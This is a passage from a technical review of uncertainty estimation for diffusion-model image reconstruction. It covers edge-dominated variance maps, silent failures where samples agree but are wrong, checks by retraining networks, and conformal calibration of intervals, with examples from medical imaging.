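BayesDiff's poor result is evidence against the version the researchers tested, but the comparison was uneven. They suggest that it did poorly because they used a diagonal Laplace approximation of the final convolutional layer. Under DDIM, BayesDiff's variance also contains only weight uncertainty. The five competing methods ran the sampler 400 times, and at least four of their maps include the noise variance that seems to mark most of the errors.

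The reported running time also looks too short. The study describes drawing 100 random samples per step for BayesDiff's covariance term but gives a total time of 0.22 seconds, about as long as two ordinary sampling runs. Passing all those samples through the denoiser should have taken closer to ten seconds.

A fairer test would draw 20 sets of last-layer weights from the same Laplace approximation and run the whole sampler 20 times with each, as was done for HyperDiff. If the map of total variance then marked the errors well, the last layer would not be the main obstacle. The study's six methods did not include FLARE or the generative uncertainty of Jazbec and colleagues. The study also covers only one model, one task and one organ, a limitation noted in the paper, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to other images.

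### Why the maps highlight edges

Uncertainty maps tend to show high variance along edges. In BayesDiff's original experiments, Kou and colleagues found it at the eyes, noses and mouths of generated faces and along the outlines of objects. *DAWN-FM* (2024), which reconstructs images by flow matching, found it along the edges of handwritten digits and explained that a small shift in a sharp boundary greatly changes the pixels there. In photographs with less distinct boundaries, the variance was spread more evenly.

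Suppose brightness jumps by 0.4 between clot and blood, and the position of the boundary varies between samples with a standard deviation of one pixel. A pixel at the average boundary is on the bright side in half the samples, so its variance is $0.4^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.04$. Two pixels away the variance is about 0.0036, and three pixels away about 0.0002. If the brightness of the whole channel also varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, each pixel's variance increases by only 0.0004. The map therefore mostly shows one-pixel shifts in the boundary, which hardly matter to a doctor.

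Mistakes in an outline also tend to lie near its edge, so a map of edges can do well in a test like the one on the aorta without measuring uncertainty. For example, if a round aorta has a radius of 30 pixels and its true channel has a radius of 22, but the model draws one of 20, the wrong pixels form a ring just outside the drawn edge. Ranking all the pixels by how close they are to that edge gives an AUROC of about 0.95. Large errors would be harder to find this way, but an AUROC of 0.83 does not show that a map can distinguish a wrong edge from a right one. The study has no such baseline. It could also have compared wrong and correct pixels at the same distance from the edge.

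Edges can distort whole-image scores too. A one-pixel error in the radius gives a Dice score of about 0.82 for a channel of radius 5 pixels, but 0.95 for one of radius 20. The smaller channel also has more edge for its area, which can raise its average variance. Whole-image scores may therefore identify failed images partly by picking out small channels. Christensen and colleagues faced a similar problem with lung nodules of different sizes and got the best results by dividing each score by the length of the nodule's border.

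Shrinking every sample before calculating the variance averages out small shifts, which makes uncertainty away from the edges easier to see. *Bayesian imaging using Plug & Play priors* (2021) did this with blurred photographs. At full resolution, the uncertainty was concentrated at edges and in textured areas, while the coarser maps showed uncertainty about larger structures, such as the bottom of a glass.

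### Errors that leave no mark

For any pixel with a true value $x^*$, the average squared error of the samples $x$ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(x-x^*)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[x]-x^*\big)^2$$

An uncertainty map shows how much the samples vary, but not how far their average is from the true value. Suppose a pixel's true value is 0.8. If half the samples give 0.3 and half give 0.8, the variance is 0.0625 and the average squared error is 0.125. If the samples instead cluster around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average squared error doubles to about 0.25, but the variance drops to 0.0004, so the map shows less uncertainty even though the error is larger.

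This can happen whenever a scan fits more than one anatomy. *High Volume Rate 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction with Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that where measurements are missing, the samples vary only within the distribution the model learned, which may not include the true anatomy. If most of the training patients had wide channels, every sample might show a wide one, even for a patient whose channel is narrow and lined with clot.

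*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for reconstruction. If two realistic images fit the same measurement, a model whose samples all lie close together must be wrong about at least one of them. The paper shows that if a model's samples fit the data and are concentrated enough, the model must transfer small false details from one image to another.

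Tests on other kinds of scan also found such errors, although the uncertainty was a useful signal overall. In *IRSDE-Despeckle*, Chen, Wu and Luke (2026) trained five diffusion models to remove the grainy noise from ultrasound images. On 400 simulated test images, the variance between the models had a correlation of 0.60 with the squared error, so it accounted for only about 36 per cent of the variation in that error. The paper distinguishes errors on which the models disagree from systematic errors they all share.

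Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *ReDiff*, generated high-quality MRI slices from the output of a weak, inexpensive scanner and measured the variance among a few samples for each slice. They counted roughly the worst tenth of the slices as failures. The fifth of slices with the highest variance contained 49 per cent of these failures, so a doctor who checked only those slices would have missed about half. They call one slice with a large error and almost no variance a silent failure. The tenth of slices with the lowest variance also failed more often than the next four tenths. They attribute this to slices with little tissue, where the samples agree because most of the picture is background, and where the quality measures become unstable.

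Iagaru and colleagues propose a check that does not rely on the model's own samples. Their algorithm uses a collection of realistic images and a formula for the measurement to estimate how different two images can be while still fitting the same data. If they can differ a lot, no reconstruction from that measurement can be fully trusted, however well the samples agree. The check suits MRI, where the formula comes from the physics of the scanner. It is harder to apply to the aorta, because no simple formula turns a contrast-enhanced scan into an ordinary one.

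## Can the size of an estimate be trusted?

FLARE's variance can rank samples correctly even though its size depends on the noise schedule. That dependence may not harm filtering, but it matters when estimating how much a pixel's value might change under other weights.

An estimate is calibrated if it has the right size on average. Among all pixels with an estimated variance of 0.01, the average squared deviation should be 0.01. Suppose half the pixels of an image have a true variance of 0.001 and the other half 0.019. An estimate of 0.010 for every pixel is right on average but doesn't show which pixels are more uncertain, while estimates of 0.0001 and 0.0019 put them in the right order but are ten times too small. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) cites several evaluations for the warning that well-calibrated uncertainty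 is not necessarily good at detecting errors.

### Retraining as a check

Weight variance cannot be checked against an outcome the way a rain forecast can, because it concerns the samples that other plausible weights would have produced, and training yields only one set of weights. It also depends on the prior, so two people with the same data can correctly calculate different values.

The most direct way to check an estimate is to draw several new training sets of the same size, train a network on each, generate a sample from the same noise draw with every network, and compare the spread of these samples with the estimate. Since new data are rarely available, researchers usually resample the images they have, either by drawing with replacement (the bootstrap) or by splitting them into parts.

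This spread is close to the posterior variance when the data outweigh the prior. In the earlier model of a mean, with 100 observations and $\lambda = 1$, the posterior variance is 0.0099 and the variance of the learned mean across datasets is 0.0098. With $\lambda = 100$, they are 0.0050 and 0.0025. A twofold difference between the estimate and this check therefore doesn't always mean the estimate is wrong.

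Under a stochastic sampler, the networks must share the injected noise as well as the starting noise. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, tested this by comparing images from two networks trained on different photographs of faces. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for images that are identical except for brightness scale and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.91 when the networks shared the injected noise and 0.02 when they did not. Replacing a fifth of the injected noise changed the image most when that fifth came from the middle of the chain.

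The main obstacle is having to train many networks. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* describes a way to separate the effect of the data from that of random training starts in classifiers. It requires training $B$ networks on the full dataset and $B$ more on each of $B$ bootstrapped datasets, which makes 30 networks for $B = 5$. *FrED* (2026), a study of how training images influence a diffusion model, used 64 random halves of the data with three starts each, or 192 networks. About 200 networks would be enough to estimate the variance of a single, normally distributed pixel to within 10 per cent.

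Chen and colleagues used a less demanding version for their ultrasound model, training five networks and leaving out a different fifth of the data for each. Any two of these networks share three quarters of their training images, so they differ less than networks trained on separate data would. For a learned mean, the variance among the five is 31 per cent of the variance between full-sized independent datasets, so one would have to multiply it by 3.2 to correct for this. The correlation with error that Chen and colleagues report is unaffected, because correlation does not depend on scale.

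### Separately trained networks often agree

The best-known retraining experiment found very little disagreement between networks when the training sets were large. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained one network on each of two sets of face photographs with no images in common. With up to 100 images per set, each network reproduced its own training images, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs resembled distorted training images. With 100,000, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly identical faces, which did not resemble images in either set.

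In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven models trained on the same dataset, CIFAR-10, that differed in architecture, training method or noise process. They generated images from 10,000 noise draws with deterministic samplers, then measured the similarity of each pair of outputs with a network built to detect copied images. Even for the two models whose outputs were least alike, about 70 per cent of the pairs passed a strict similarity threshold. Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, two older kinds of generative model, did not show this similarity.

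*The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) found the same among independently trained CIFAR-10 models and among published versions of Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion result is weaker evidence, since one version may be a continuation of another.

The figures of Emmerling and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much uncertainty about the weights remains. When their two networks shared all the noise, the average similarity was 0.93. If this behaves like a correlation, the average squared difference between the two outputs is $2(1-0.93) = 0.14$ times the variance among faces. Half of that, 7 per cent, is the variance due to training. The standard deviation is then about a quarter of the spread among different faces, which is noticeable but much smaller than the effect of the noise.

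More data should reduce it further. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, analysed a denoiser that is linear in its input, which learns only the mean and covariance of the training images. Two halves of a large collection have nearly the same mean and covariance, so linear denoisers trained on each half make nearly the same images. These images also look similar to those made by neural networks. When the number of training images $n$ is large, the linear denoiser's variance between datasets is proportional to $1/n$. By that rule, training on a million faces instead of 100,000 would cut the 7 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

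Neural networks do not follow the rule exactly. Wang and colleagues trained networks on pairs of separate datasets with 300 to 30,000 images each, and the networks disagreed much more than the linear theory predicts. As the datasets grew, the disagreement fell mainly in the broad patterns that vary most between images. In finer detail, it stayed about the same or rose. The theory does predict that detail needs more data, and it gave some indication of which noise draws would cause the most disagreement, with a rank correlation of 0.33 over 1,000 draws.

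In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 faces and gave both the same noisy photographs. The networks' corrections were nearly the same when the noise was strong, but their similarity was only 0.55 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Corrections for such weak noise barely change the picture, so a score computed only from the last denoising steps can show considerable disagreement between networks that would generate almost the same image.

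For common subjects and ample data, then, little of the variation between samples comes from the weights, and an estimate that attributed half the variation to the weights would probably be much too high. This does not hold for rare subjects within a large dataset. In the DECU experiment described earlier, networks agreed less on classes with few training images. An average can also hide a few noise draws on which networks differ completely, and those may be the ones a filter is meant to catch.

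### When every network makes the same mistake

Models can agree without being accurate, and this is clearest with small datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on the same few images agreed well because they had all memorised them. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on different small datasets, and the outputs differed. An ensemble that varies only the random start can therefore give a low uncertainty estimate when data are scarce, so a proper check has to vary the data too.

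Training networks on different datasets does not reveal a bias that all the datasets share. Suppose half of all street scenes are daytime scenes with an average brightness of 0.6, and half are night scenes with an average of 0.2. Each dataset has 10,000 photographs, all of daytime scenes, and their brightness has a standard deviation of 0.1. Networks that learn the average from these datasets give about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between networks. The true average is 0.4, so the error is 200 times as large as that standard deviation. Retraining on random subsets of a dataset would confirm the 0.001 without revealing the error.

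Splitting the data by source can reveal some bias of this kind. When Wang and colleagues made two halves differ in their mean or variance, networks trained on them agreed much less than networks trained on random halves. A hospital could similarly train one network per scanner and compare them. But splitting can't reveal bias from something the whole dataset lacks, such as night scenes in a collection of daytime images.

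A network can also be unable to represent the truth, or learn it badly from any realistic amount of data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this with 100,000 computer-drawn images of a disk, which differed only in the disk's position and size and in the brightness of the disk and background. Five numbers describe such an image, so when the noise is faint, the ideal denoiser keeps only changes in those five numbers. The trained network also kept wavy patterns along the disk's edge and across the background, and it fell further short of the ideal as the noise got fainter. In another test, they rearranged the pixels of every face image in the same way, which loses no information, and the network performed much worse. Both faults reflect how the network is built, and training again on fresh images would presumably reproduce them.

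Kadkhodaie and colleagues point out that one can measure the variance between networks without knowing the ideal denoiser, but not the error the networks share. Limited data can cause shared errors too. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on 3,000 faces made images that were too smooth and too close to the average face. This bias towards the average disappeared only at about 30,000 training images.

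A posterior confined to one solution causes a different problem, because it leaves out the variance between solutions. Suppose a model predicts $w^2 + wx$, and all 100 training observations have $x = 0$ and an average outcome of 1. Both $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ match this average exactly, but for a new input $x = 1$, the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 0. A Laplace approximation centred on $w = 1$ gives this prediction a variance of about 0.02, while the variance over both solutions is about 1. When data are plentiful, separately trained image models make much the same images despite having very different weights, which suggests that the problem is minor in that case.

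Agreement may be weaker in reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues used their models to fill in missing parts of images. Models of the same type still agreed, but agreement fell markedly between convolutional networks and transformers. An ensemble of only one type would not capture that disagreement.

### Comparing intervals with the truth

Reconstruction has the advantage that researchers can collect cases where they know the true image. They can then measure coverage, the share of those cases in which the truth lies inside the stated interval.

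Intervals from diffusion models often contain the true value less frequently than they should. *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly* (2026) tested eight samplers for MRI reconstruction from incomplete measurements. On average, their 90 per cent intervals covered the truth only 68.3 per cent of the time. Coverage was 32.0 per cent for the DDNM sampler and 90.6 per cent for EDM. But DDNM had the best balance of accuracy and calibration in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which filled in missing readings from a particle detector. A sampler's calibration on one task is evidently a poor guide to its calibration on another.

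The simplest correction is to multiply every standard deviation by one factor, chosen on held-out cases. If errors on those cases are typically 1.8 times the stated standard deviation, the factor is 1.8. Calibration may still be imperfect on new cases. In *Physics-Informed Sequential Reconstruction of Scanning Probe Microscopy Images with Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), which does not use a diffusion model, calibration on 54 cases raised the coverage of 95 per cent intervals on 54 other cases from 73.6 to 91.9 per cent.

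Conformal prediction chooses the factor in a way that guarantees coverage. For each of $n$ held-out cases, one divides the size of the error by the uncertainty estimate $u$:

$$s_i = \frac{\lvert x_i^* - \hat x_i\rvert}{u_i}$$

Here $x_i^*$ is the true value and $\hat x_i$ the prediction. With the ratios sorted in increasing order, $\hat q$ is the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The interval for a new case is $\hat x \pm \hat q u$, which misses the true value with probability at most $\alpha$. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction in knowledge-based radiotherapy planning* (2026) uses intervals of this form for the radiation dose at each point of a patient's body.

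With 19 held-out cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\hat q$ is the largest of the 19 ratios. If the new case comes from the same pool, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so the chance that it exceeds $\hat q$ is at most one in 20, which gives the 95 per cent guarantee. With 18 cases, no finite factor could guarantee 95 per cent. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration and Gompertz-Inspired Regularization* (2026) used 19 calibration patients, so at the 95 per cent level one unusual patient could determine the width of every patient's interval.

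The counting argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new cases must be equally probable. A new scanner or a sicker group of patients breaks this condition. Treating pixels as separate cases can break it too, because pixels from one patient resemble each other. The radiotherapy study therefore calibrates by patient. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, describes the same problem with nearby places on a map.

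Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is marginal, meaning it applies to the average over all cases. If one patient in ten has a lesion, a method could cover 50 per cent of the lesion cases and 94.4 per cent of the others and still reach 90 per cent overall. The MRI study shows a similar gap, although its correction anchors part of the image to the measurements and is not the conformal procedure above. It brought average coverage to 90.0 per cent for the parts it anchored, but coverage inside lesions was only 59.2 to 84.2 per cent, depending on the sampler.

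### Conformal sets for whole images

Ekmekci and Cetin (2025), in *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging*, applied conformal prediction to a diffusion model that reconstructs handwritten digits from 10 per cent of their pixels. Their method draws 32 samples from each of five separately trained networks and uses these 160 samples to form a set of images that should contain the true one at a chosen rate. The set is roughly every image within a certain distance of at least one sample, and calibration determines the distance.

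They randomly split 200 digits into 100 for calibration and 100 for testing, and repeated this 100 times. Across 100 miss rates between 1 and 99 per cent, average coverage was very close to the target. When they instead set the distance from 100 training images, the sets were larger than necessary. Calibration therefore made the method less cautious here, whereas most of the MRI samplers needed to become more cautious.

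A separate experiment on CT used a generative adversarial network in place of the diffusion model and trained it on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of 11,220 images. The average epistemic estimate fell as the amount of training data grew. This confirms that the estimate moves in the right direction, but doesn't show whether its size is correct.

Conformal prediction can't confirm the size either, because it compares predictions with the truth and so measures total error. Suppose the average squared error of a reconstruction is 0.10, of which 0.04 comes from ambiguity in the measurement, 0.01 from uncertainty about the weights and 0.05 from a mistake that all the networks share. A method that correctly estimates the first two parts reports a total variance of 0.05. Calibration would roughly double that total to match the error, but doubling both parts would raise the epistemic estimate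 from 0.01, which was correct, to 0.02.

The guarantee doesn't require a good uncertainty estimate. Even if someone assigned the values of $u$ to cases at random, $\hat q$ would grow until the intervals covered enough of the true values. The intervals would be wider, so average width at equal coverage is a better test of an estimate than coverage alone.

The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can also lose their meaning while the estimate of total uncertainty remains useful. *CUPA-T2* (August 2026), a method for mapping T2*, an MRI property of tissue, deliberately aligns its predicted aleatoric variance with the epistemic uncertainty of the underlying reconstruction, and the correlation between the two rose significantly. Even if the resulting intervals had the right coverage, they would not show how much of the uncertainty more training data could remove.

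### Pictures with no true version

None of this applies to a picture generated from noise alone, because the error in the numerator of $s_i$ can't be computed without a true image. The nearest training image can't serve as a substitute, because a good new picture should differ from every training image.

People can still label generated pictures as faulty or sound. Suppose they find 19 faulty ones, and a filter rejects every picture that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of these. If the next faulty picture comes from the same pool, it has at most a one in 20 chance of slipping through. This guarantee depends only on how the scores rank the pictures, so it holds whatever the scale of the score. If the score barely distinguishes faulty pictures from sound ones, the filter would reject nearly all the sound ones too.

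One could calibrate the variance itself by using a second network, trained on separate data, in place of the truth. For each of 99 noise draws, one would divide the distance between the two networks' pictures by the uncertainty score. The 90th smallest of these ratios would be $\hat q$. For a new noise draw, the distance between the pictures would then be at most $\hat q$ times the score with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The guarantee would cover only these two networks, and both pictures could still have the same fault.
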